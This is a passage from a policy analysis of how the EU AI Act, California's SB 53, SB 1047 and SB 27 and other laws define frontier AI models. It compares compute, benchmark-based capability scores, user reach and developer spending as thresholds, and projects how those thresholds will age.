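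They prefer this sum to other measures of distance because it adds up across successive changes. If a second company raised the same scores by another 0.8 in total, the model would be 2.0 away from the original. This would help when a chain of companies each made a modest change. The Commission's guidelines don't specify whether the last company in such a chain should compare its compute with that used for the original model or for the version it received.

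The study also considers comparing answers to individual questions, using a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probability agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would choose the same answer by chance. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on about 1%, so the expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually choose the same answer 90% of the time, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.7. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

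The two methods can give opposite results. If a modified model got different questions right but its domain scores stayed the same, only CAPA would show a change. If it answered as before on all but the hardest questions and did far better on those, its domain scores would rise but CAPA would barely change. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the domain scores, because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by breadth and because CAPA depends more on the choice of benchmark. But domain scores measure what a model can do, not what it is inclined to do, so they could miss the loss of safety training. The study suggests adding a profile of the model's propensities but leaves the details to later work.

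Testing every modified model would be burdensome, so the study also examines whether compute, cost or the amount of data could predict the change in behaviour. It proposes applying one technique at different strengths to several models and checking whether the strength predicts how far their scores move. For quantisation, researchers might compress GPT-2 and two other models to 8, 6 and 4 bits per parameter.

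Pacchiardi and colleagues did not run these experiments, and they leave the threshold to policymakers. They conclude that nobody can link such measures to behaviour without evidence. This casts doubt on the one-third rule, which the guidelines justify by what the Commission expects, without citing any measurements.

### Fine-tuning under California's law

SB 53 measures compute separately for the model and the developer. The model's total includes later fine-tuning. Under the definitions that the California Department of Technology reproduces, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model.

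If a company fine-tunes another developer's model, originally trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, using 10^24 more, the result is still a frontier model. But the company has used only a hundredth of the threshold amount, so it is not a frontier developer and has no duties under SB 53, even if it earns billions of dollars a year. The same is true under New York's law.

The wording is less clear when two companies share the work. Suppose one trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 4 × 10^25. The model's total includes modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This could mean that the two amounts are added together, which would make this a frontier model without a frontier developer, or that each developer counts only its own, in which case it is not a frontier model. Either way, nobody has duties under SB 53. The difference would matter under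 a law like the FRONTIER Act, which would let officials restrict a frontier model regardless of who made it.

It is also unclear how far the original developer is responsible for other people's changes. A frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model (Mayer Brown, 2025), but the law doesn't define the phrase. The blog post *More on SB 53* argues that the law needs to be clearer about third-party modifications. The natural reading is that the company that deploys the modified version must report on it, so the original developer need not report on a version that others have made and released.

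### Clauses on fine-tuned and distilled models that did not survive

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have explicitly covered some modified models. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, its final version included any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. An earlier version, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, had the same compute threshold but no minimum cost. The minimum would have begun to matter only once prices had fallen by about three quarters, because 3 × 10^25 operations on H100s cost about $42 million at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation.

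The table shows how much compute a modifier would need to use before it took on a developer's duties.

| Law | Modifying Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25) | Modifying Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Fine-tuning clause does not apply | 3 × 10^25 |

Distilled models raise a different problem because they can have few parameters and cost little to train but inherit much of a stronger model's ability. New York's original RAISE Act covered models distilled from frontier models. The 2026 amendment removed that clause when it adopted California's definitions, which don't mention distillation. A distilled model now counts as a frontier model in either state only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations.

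The EU has no special rule for distilled models either. The stronger model's training doesn't count towards the total, so a small distilled model will usually be below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can still designate it if it is capable enough.

### Whether small modifiers should have duties

CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) that both states' laws concentrate on large developers, although downstream companies can modify models in ways that make them less safe. It also wants California to clarify that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified.

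The usual reply is that small modifiers should not bear a developer's full duties. The insurer in the example above knows little about how Meta trained Llama, and evaluating the whole model could cost far more than fine-tuning it. The European Commission defends its high threshold by arguing that most developers should be able to build on existing models without excessive regulatory burden.

CCIA is right about the gap, but its two requests conflict. If California relieved the original developer of responsibility for modified versions and gave the modifier no duties, nobody would have to assess a frontier model that someone had made more dangerous. The reply is an argument only against giving modifiers full duties. The EU limits the paperwork for ordinary modified models to the modification itself. A similar limit could work for safety, with modifiers assessing only the risks that their own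 changes might raise, but the EU does not offer that in its upper tier, and California has no modifier duties that could be limited this way.

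## Choosing what a legal definition should measure

Most of the laws described so far sort models mainly by training compute. Legislators could instead use a model's tested capability, its training cost, its developer's revenue or research spending, or how widely people use the model. Several laws and bills combine two of these measures.

When the California Department of Technology reviews the definitions in California's SB 53 each year, it must consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that they are covered, how complicated the check is, and whether anyone else can verify the answer. These criteria closely resemble three in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which came out a few months before the law passed. The governor had asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047.

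California's list leaves out how well a measure tracks risk, but Recital 111 of the EU AI Act says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. The table applies all four criteria.

| Measure | Known before training? | Simple to determine? | Verifiable by outsiders? | Fit with risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Yes, as an estimate | Fairly | In principle, from cloud companies' records | Loose |
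| Tested capability | No, only as a forecast | No | Yes, if they can run the model | Closer, if the tests cover dangerous skills |
| Training cost | Yes, as an estimate | Less than compute, because prices vary | Partly | Loose, and changes with prices |
| Developer's revenue | Yes, if based on the previous year | Yes | Yes, where accounts are public | Very weak |
| Developer's research spending | Mostly, from budgets | Only with accounting rules | By auditors | Weak for one model, better for a company |
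| Reach | No | Fairly, for whoever serves the model | Hardly, without companies' records | Good for widespread harms, poor for catastrophic ones |

The measures available early tend to be the least informative about danger. Much of the argument is about how to combine an early, crude measure with a later, better one.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. They argue that compute rises with capability, is easy to calculate, and can be estimated before training starts. It is also hard to evade, because a developer that cuts compute while using the same methods gets a weaker model, whereas it might lower a benchmark score without making the model less useful. Cloud companies can check compute use without seeing the model's design or data. Because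 compute costs money, a high threshold spares universities and most start-ups.

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is an indirect measure of risk. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. If each of these three links had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. Risk also depends on factors that can't be measured from the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

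Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute only to decide which models to examine more closely. A developer above the threshold would notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which safety measures were needed. Some precautions, such as protecting the parameters from theft, could apply from the start and be dropped later if they proved unnecessary. They add that most rules on AI should not depend on compute, since a hiring tool, for example, can discriminate whatever the size of its model.

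SB 53 partly follows this pattern. Compute determines who is a frontier developer, and the capability thresholds in a large developer's own safety framework determine how that developer handles a particular model. The EU's presumption also works as a filter, although all the upper-tier duties apply while the Commission considers a rebuttal.

### What compute misses

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions built on nested proxies easily stop serving their purpose. Three developments since 2024 have made this problem worse.

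One change is the growth of training after pre-training. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to it, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. By January 2025, the figure for DeepSeek's R1 was roughly 20%. Cursor used far more compute to adapt Kimi K2.5 than Moonshot had used to train it. A rule that followed Heim and Koessler's advice today would miss much of the training that makes some models capable. The EU and California were right to include later stages, even though this makes the total harder to calculate.

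For now, compute's advantage over other measures in verifiability is mostly potential. Cloud companies could check compute figures, but regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain still have no independent technical way to do so.

The most serious gap concerns inference, the computing a model does when it answers. A model can reason at length, or make many attempts and pick the best, and solve problems it would otherwise fail. Suppose a model with 40 billion active parameters writes a 1,000-token answer, which takes about 8 × 10^13 FLOP. If it first reasons for 99,000 tokens, inference compute increases a hundredfold, but training compute stays the same.

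*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the EU AI Act, the revoked Executive Order 14110 and Britain's emerging rules, and found that none of their thresholds accounts for inference. The paper suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that uses more compute at inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the reduction surely varies by task. Extra attempts help most where the answers can be checked, as in mathematics or programming, and less where the model lacks the necessary knowledge.

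Even so, Ansari keeps compute thresholds as a preliminary screen. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues advise against using compute alone and say that it may work best as a first filter, if regulators use it at all. Critics and defenders of compute thresholds therefore disagree less than they seem to, but they don't settle what happens to a dangerous model below the threshold. Later tests can clear harmless models that the filter catches, but they can't correct for a dangerous model that it misses. The EU can designate such a model, while California has no way to do so.

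### One score from several benchmarks

A legal definition could instead measure capability directly. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, another of the Joint Research Centre's external studies, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) worked out how the EU might do this. The AI Act's upper tier is for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so the researchers needed a single scale for ranking models.

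Its worked example uses four public benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions with ten options each
- GPQA-diamond, hard questions that can take an expert more than 30 minutes
- the most difficult level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems
- HumanEval, a set of programming tasks

For real use, the study would add two tests of models working as agents, one on software repairs and one on machine-learning engineering.

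#### How the score works

Hobbhahn and colleagues started with the results of 33 models on the four benchmarks. They standardised each benchmark by subtracting the average result and dividing by a measure of spread, so that a test with widely scattered results would not dominate the analysis. Then they applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark results that varies most between models. If models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, this combination can serve as a measure of general capability.

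The result is a formula that any developer can fill in, with each benchmark result written as a fraction:

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The last step is to choose a reference model on the borderline of the upper tier and use its score as the threshold. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o for illustration. This gives a threshold of 0.98 with the rounded weights above and 0.99 with the exact ones.

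| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH | HumanEval | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

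Eight of the 33 models score above GPT-4o. Using that score as the cutoff would reverse the tiers that the EU's upper compute threshold assigns to two models. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the threshold in training but scores below GPT-4o, while DeepSeek-V3 used a third of it but scores well above GPT-4o. The score fits the Act's own definition better, because that definition concerns capability.

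The choice of reference model is a policy decision that can't be derived from the statistics. If o1-preview had been the reference, only it and o3-mini would have qualified. Hobbhahn and colleagues say that by July 2025 o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference than GPT-4o, but they leave the choice to the regulator.

#### Whether one number is enough

In the study's data, the main component explains 69% of the variation between models, the second 18% and the third 6%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a much larger analysis, also supports using one number. It reports that a single dimension approximates results on 39 benchmarks very well. "Claudiness" is a joking name for the main pattern that this dimension doesn't capture.

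*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues the opposite by including people in the comparison. Most people score almost perfectly on some abstract reasoning puzzles and close to chance on GPQA, whereas many models do the reverse, so no single ranking can describe both people and models. This matters less for a law that only compares models with one another, but it would matter if a developer built a model with very uneven abilities, such as one that was outstanding at cyberattack and mediocre at everything else.

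Hobbhahn and colleagues also tested how much errors in the data change the ranking. Adding random errors of about five percentage points to every result gave a Kendall's tau of 0.91, where 1 means that two rankings are identical. This means that 23 of the 528 pairs of models swapped places. They consider this robust enough for practical purposes. It is for the ranking as a whole, but small errors can still change which models near a legal threshold fall above it. Mistral Large is 0.05 below GPT-4o, and another two percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have put it over the threshold.

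DeepSeek-R1 was one of the leading models of early 2025, and Bommasani and colleagues list it as a frontier model. In this table, however, it ranks below Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, because it kept reaching its token limit before giving an answer. The study acknowledges this and calls its data a proof of concept. But to save money, it proposes that developers run MMLU-Pro first. A model scoring below 65% would be presumed not to have high-impact capabilities and would not be tested further. R1 scored 49.9%, so no later test would have corrected the mistake.

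The remedy is to standardise the tests, so the study specifies the prompting method, the sampling settings and the number of runs. It also proposes that if a regulator uses the same methods and gets much better results from a model than the developer did, the regulator's figure should count. To deter developers from deliberately scoring low, the study relies partly on their concern for their reputation, since a low published score puts off customers. This would not deter a company that keeps its best model for internal use.

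#### What saturated benchmarks do to the score

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, which the study defines as the three most capable models scoring within one percentage point of the maximum. According to the study, HumanEval may already have been saturated in May 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 have largely solved benchmarks of its generation.

When models answer nearly every test question correctly, their scores bunch together near the maximum. A perfect model would score 4.90, and o3-mini had reached 3.11 by early 2025. If two current models got 97% and 99% on all four tests, their scores would differ by 0.20, a tenth of the difference between GPT-4o and o3-mini, even if one of them were far better at real work. The formula could still show that both are better than GPT-4o, but it could no longer identify the most advanced models, as the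 Act requires.

Some benchmarks stop being useful before they meet the study's definition of saturation. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 97%, so the best models can all level off there without coming within one percentage point of 100%. Hobbhahn and colleagues let the regulator lower the ceiling in such cases.

They propose updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. New benchmarks require new weights, so the regulator must also retest a range of older models, some of which may no longer be available. As with any definition based on rank, a model could also leave the upper tier without becoming any safer.

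#### Testing for danger instead of general ability

A model behind the frontier could still help with a cyberattack or a weapon, and general tests might not reveal it. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) therefore proposes a second trigger based on safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful skills and behaviour. The paper cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations. Tests for cyber offence are quite mature, but those for harmful manipulation are at an early stage.

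To save money, Vanschoren would run the expensive safety tests only on models that pass a capability threshold or are intended for high-risk uses. A weaker general model with one dangerous skill and no declared high-risk use would therefore still go untested.

### Definitions by trait

A legislator can also describe the abilities that cause concern in words and decide later how to measure them, as Executive Order 14110 did. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples were weapons, cyberattacks and evading human control, much the same as those Anderljung and colleagues had given for frontier models.

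This definition describes the danger far better than a number does, but a developer cannot check it by calculation. The order therefore set a second definition for its reporting duties, a threshold of 10^26 operations, which would apply until the Department of Commerce wrote a more detailed one. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that the broad definition depends on subjective judgements, whereas the threshold gives companies an objective test.

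The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would use traits to decide which AI systems to ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in Congress in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with at least one of a list of "precursor" traits. The magazine Reason objected in November 2026, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, that the bill would cover systems already in use.

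The same month, Casar named a narrower measure as a priority for the next Congress, a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Prohibiting an activity instead of a kind of system would avoid some of the difficulty, though it does not rebut the charge. Trait lists are risky in general because abilities come in degrees. A trait defined without a level can include ordinary products, and adding a level means tests are needed again. If a definition covers too much, a reporting rule like the 2023 order's creates some extra paperwork, but a ban makes lawful products illegal.

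### Counting users

Neither compute nor capability measures a model's reach. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act already requires the Commission to consider the number of registered end users when it decides whether to designate a model. A model is also presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) examine how to turn a model's reach into a working test. They focus on harms that arise only because many people use the same model. If a chatbot leans slightly to one side in politics or repeats stereotypes about women, the effect of a single conversation is negligible, but across millions of users it could shift public opinion. Even a model that is not advanced could have this effect. They judge that reach alone could not plausibly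 cause a catastrophe, but that harms of this kind are almost certainly happening now.

The study defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Reading an article that a model wrote does not count, because otherwise nearly everyone on the internet would be a user of every major model. Someone who sends a single request out of curiosity probably shouldn't count either, so the study proposes a minimum number of requests per month but doesn't specify the number.

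Counting users is easy when people log in to a chatbot, but harder when businesses connect to a model through an API, an interface for other software. If a developer has 500 API customers and one of them runs an app with three million users, the developer sees only 500 users. Röttger and colleagues therefore want every organisation that makes a model available, including the company behind the app, to report its users, and the regulator would add up the reports for each model. The total here would be 3,000,500, which is one too many because it includes the app company as well as its users, but the error is trivial.

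They rejected easier sources. Downloads and online mentions show popularity, not use. Surveys fail because the law applies to models, and most ChatGPT users don't know which model they are using.

The scheme needs two thresholds. A company would start reporting once it served thousands of users, which would probably bring in hundreds of companies, according to the study. A model's reach would count towards systemic risk at a much higher threshold, probably millions of users. Nobody has the data to set either number well, so reporting would begin several months before the thresholds took effect. The study does not address whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand these reports.

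Regulating by reach has a precedent in the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For AI models, though, reach fails California's first criterion, because nobody has used a model before its release. As Bommasani and colleagues observe in the California report, a regulator can hardly require a developer to handle training data well if the developer learns only after deployment that it is covered. A threshold based on reach would also miss a dangerous model that a company uses only internally. Reach would work better as an additional way to bring models under regulation, with duties suited to widely used models. For example, protecting parameters from theft does little about political bias, but testing for bias and publishing the results might help.

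### How "or" and "and" changed SB 1047

When a definition has more than one test, whether "and" or "or" joins them matters as much as the numbers. For example, the drafters of California's vetoed SB 1047 tried both words within a few months. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares the two versions.

The version the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much computing in 2024. The final version dropped the performance test. It kept the 10^26 threshold but added a requirement that the computing cost more than $100 million. The table applies both versions to three invented models.

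| Model | May 2024: compute or performance | Final: compute and cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, costing $280 million | Covered | Covered |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, costing $60 million after prices fall | Covered | Not covered |
| 3 × 10^25 operations, performing like a 2024 model trained with 10^26 | Covered | Not covered |

An extra test joined by "or" can only add models to the definition, while one joined by "and" can only remove them. The May version guarded against missing capable models that developers had trained efficiently, and the final version guarded against burdening developers of cheap models. Industry pressure at least partly explains the change, since the amendments followed complaints that the bill would stifle innovation.

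The performance test was also flawed. It compared new models with one trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024, but Heim and Koessler thought that year that probably no such model existed. Developers would have had to guess how it would perform. The Joint Research Centre study's method avoids this problem by using a real reference model with published scores.

The cost test was also less clear than it looked. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* says that 10^26 operations would already have cost more than $100 million, so the new condition made no immediate difference. Heim and Koessler put the cost at about $70 million, using a chip rental price they called optimistic. At that cost, the condition would have exempted some models from the first day. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, the figure is $140 million. The bill required developers to use average market prices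 for cloud computing, as they reasonably assessed them, and those assessments could be disputed. A cost test adds uncertainty about prices to any uncertainty about compute. Its real purpose is to spare developers with little money, and it is hard to see how it helps to measure risk.

The final bill would also have let a state agency set a new compute threshold from 2027 onward, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold.

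### Regulating developers instead of models

Some duties are better applied to a developer than to a model. A security programme protects all of a developer's models, and research with AI agents can be risky before there is a finished model to classify. If the law covers the developer, it also has less to gain from splitting its compute among several models, or distilling a large model into a small one, to avoid regulation.

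Choosing which developers to cover is difficult. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size, such as the number of employees. DeepSeek showed that a small organisation can build an influential model. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may also look small by conventional measures, while a big bank or carmaker that is only experimenting with AI would look large. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar concern in his 2024 veto message, which objected that SB 1047 did not protect against risk from small developers, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*.

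SB 53 only partly follows the advice. It defines a frontier model by compute alone, and it uses revenue, a general measure of size, to decide which frontier developers have heavier duties. Because a developer must meet both thresholds to have those duties, the carmaker is not covered, but a well-funded start-up with low revenue stays in the lighter tier. In response to the veto message, the bill gives all frontier developers basic transparency duties, though a small developer whose model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations still has none.

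#### The spending test in SB 27

Research spending is a more specific measure, and a new Californian bill uses it. State senator Josh Becker and the attorney general, Rob Bonta, presented SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026, as White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. It would apply mainly to "very large frontier developers". According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, a developer falls into this group if it meets two conditions:

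- It has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, counting computing and staff pay.
- It has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) says that the bill targets the five fastest-moving companies.

A test of the developer suits this bill because it would limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into frontier research, and make the company wait before using a new model to speed up that research. The first limit depends on how a company divides its resources, which can't be determined from facts about a single model. The bill sets no minimum revenue, so it would also cover a company funded entirely by investors. Judged by V3, DeepSeek would have been outside the bill in early 2025, because that model used a third of the required compute.

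Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, which makes their criticisms somewhat more credible. They note that only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP counts towards the $1 billion. A company could move much of its research to models just below that line, which are improving quickly as training becomes more efficient, and perhaps escape the category while giving up little. It could also let start-ups do research with its models, which would not count towards its own limit. And because the bill lets each developer choose how to measure its computing power, a company could pick the method that makes its research share look smallest.

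The first of these problems comes from tying the spending test to a compute threshold. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Counting all spending on general-purpose AI research, whatever the model size, would close that route into the lighter category, but auditors would then have to separate such research from ordinary product development.

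Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, also endorses the bill but expects "some very good objections" to its main provisions. Mowshowitz writes that a year earlier, the fear of poor or overly aggressive implementation would have ruled out endorsing such a bill. The bill may also conflict with federal law. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the draft Great American AI Act could override some of California's proposals if Congress adopted it as written.

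SB 27 would also give California two meanings of "frontier model". It uses the term for foundation models above 10^25 FLOP, while SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26. A model between the two thresholds would be a frontier model under SB 27 but not under SB 53.

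## Setting the threshold number and keeping it up to date

Most of these laws use a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, figures that date from the last three months of 2023. Since then the largest training runs have become far larger, which makes a fixed threshold look too low. Developers have also learned to get a given ability from much less compute, which makes it look too high. Anyone correcting the threshold has to decide which error matters more.

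### Where the two numbers came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023, when no known model had used that much compute. OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of the time, had taken about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, so the threshold was almost five times higher. Anderljung and colleagues had mentioned the same figure in a footnote that July. The drafters of the order were evidently thinking of the next generation of models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before any model had crossed the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first to do so.

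The EU's negotiators agreed on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. The Commission said at the time that this captured the most advanced models, namely GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Epoch AI puts Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Its list also includes Inflection-2, which the start-up Inflection AI announced in November 2023 and reported training with 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. By the time the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, at least a dozen models on the list had come out.

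The EU set its threshold just below the training compute of the best existing models, and the United States set its threshold above it. This probably explains the tenfold gap better than any disagreement about danger. Nobody had measured the point at which models become dangerous, and that point is very unlikely to be a round power of ten.

### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP runs to about the middle of 2025 and contains 33 models from 12 developers. Epoch AI thought another 22 models were below that threshold but could not rule out that they were above it. It rates its compute estimates as high-precision for nine of the 33 listed models, low-precision for 14 and speculative for ten.

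When a developer had published too little to calculate training compute directly, Epoch AI often estimated it from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted a curve showing how scores rise with training compute, then used the curve to estimate a model's compute from its score. It then took the median of these estimates across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly place it above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

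Only two models on the list, Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI calls the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative and thinks the true one could be as low as 5 × 10^25. Grok 4, which followed in July 2025, is also estimated to exceed 10^26.

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected how many more models would exceed a given threshold. It first estimated the size of the largest training run in each future year from spending on chips, the chips' performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest one roughly as they have been since 2010, adjusting for how many developers stay close to the leader. It drew random samples from this distribution to estimate the number of models above each threshold. The three scenarios differ mainly in how much companies invest and how many of them keep up.

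| Scenario | Largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

Even the conservative scenario has 61 models above the threshold in 2030. But the extremes differ about eightfold at both dates, which is a wide range for anyone planning the size of a regulator. Epoch AI also used judgement in setting the inputs, lowering its investment figures for the median and aggressive scenarios after finding that the original ones implied an unreasonable demand for electricity in 2030.

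The projection counts only "notable" models, meaning those that are highly cited, widely used, expensive, historically important or the best at something. This restriction matters little near the frontier but a lot at lower levels of training compute. Of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP in 2025, only 156 were notable. As the largest models move further above 10^26 FLOP, the projection will miss more of the models over that threshold. It also counts a model and any versions made by training it further as one entry, as with DeepSeek-V3 and R1. A law that treats some heavily modified models as new, as the EU's does, would cover more models than this method counts.

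*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecast from the research institute GovAI, gives similar numbers. It projects 103 to 306 foundation models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. If Epoch AI's median count grew at a steady rate between 2027 and 2030, it would be about 120 at the end of 2028, which is within the second range. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same Epoch AI database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

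Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with many models or raise their thresholds. But the number of developers should grow more slowly than the number of models, and some of the heaviest compliance work is done once per developer rather than for each model. Under SB 53, for example, a company writes one safety framework however many frontier models it has.

### The same ability for less compute

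Better designs, cleaner data and better training methods let a new model match an old one with less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated how quickly this happens using more than 200 evaluations of language models between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

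The table applies these rates to an ability that at first takes 10^26 FLOP of training.

| Halving time | Gain per year | FLOP needed after two years | FLOP needed after three years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^23 | 17 months |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 27 months |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 47 months |

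By the central estimate, an ability that would have taken 10^26 FLOP to train when Biden signed the order in October 2023 takes about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in December 2026, which is well below even the EU's threshold.

Ho and colleagues based their estimate on how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to whether they can do anything dangerous. Their data also ends before reinforcement learning became a large part of training, so the current rate could be quite different. Recent comparisons suggest it may be faster. DeepSeek-V3 appeared five months after Llama 3.1 405B, used less than a tenth of the compute, and had a much higher combined benchmark score, as calculated by Hobbhahn and colleagues. But one pair of models is not enough to establish a rate, and Llama may have been inefficient for its time.

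The price of using a model has fallen faster than the compute needed to train one, and it is a mistake to use the price trend in this calculation. Prices also fall because chips get cheaper, providers accept lower margins, and large models are replaced by small ones distilled from them. None of these changes reduces the number of operations needed to train a model from scratch to a given level of capability.

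A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many models and still miss some that matter. On Epoch AI's median projection, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover more than 200 models in 2030, many of them unremarkable by then. A new model with abilities that seemed alarming in 2023 could need so little compute that it would fall below the threshold. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the unremarkable models, but it would also miss more of the worrying ones.

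### Fixed, rising and relative thresholds

Legislators could write a rule that updates the threshold automatically. The rule could change it on a schedule, such as doubling it every year, or set it at some fraction of the largest training run so far. A third option, which gets less attention, is to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, so that it keeps tracking the same level of ability.

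The table compares these rules, all starting from a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The figures are based on a largest training run of 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026, growing by a factor of 4.6 each year, the rate in Epoch AI's median scenario. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects similar growth, with the largest models of 2030 using 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025.

| | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
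| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest training run | 10^27 | 2.1 × 10^28 | 4.5 × 10^29 |
| Fixed threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Rising threshold, doubling every year | 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| Relative threshold, a tenth of the largest run | 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 4.5 × 10^28 |
| Falling threshold, halving every eight months | 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 |

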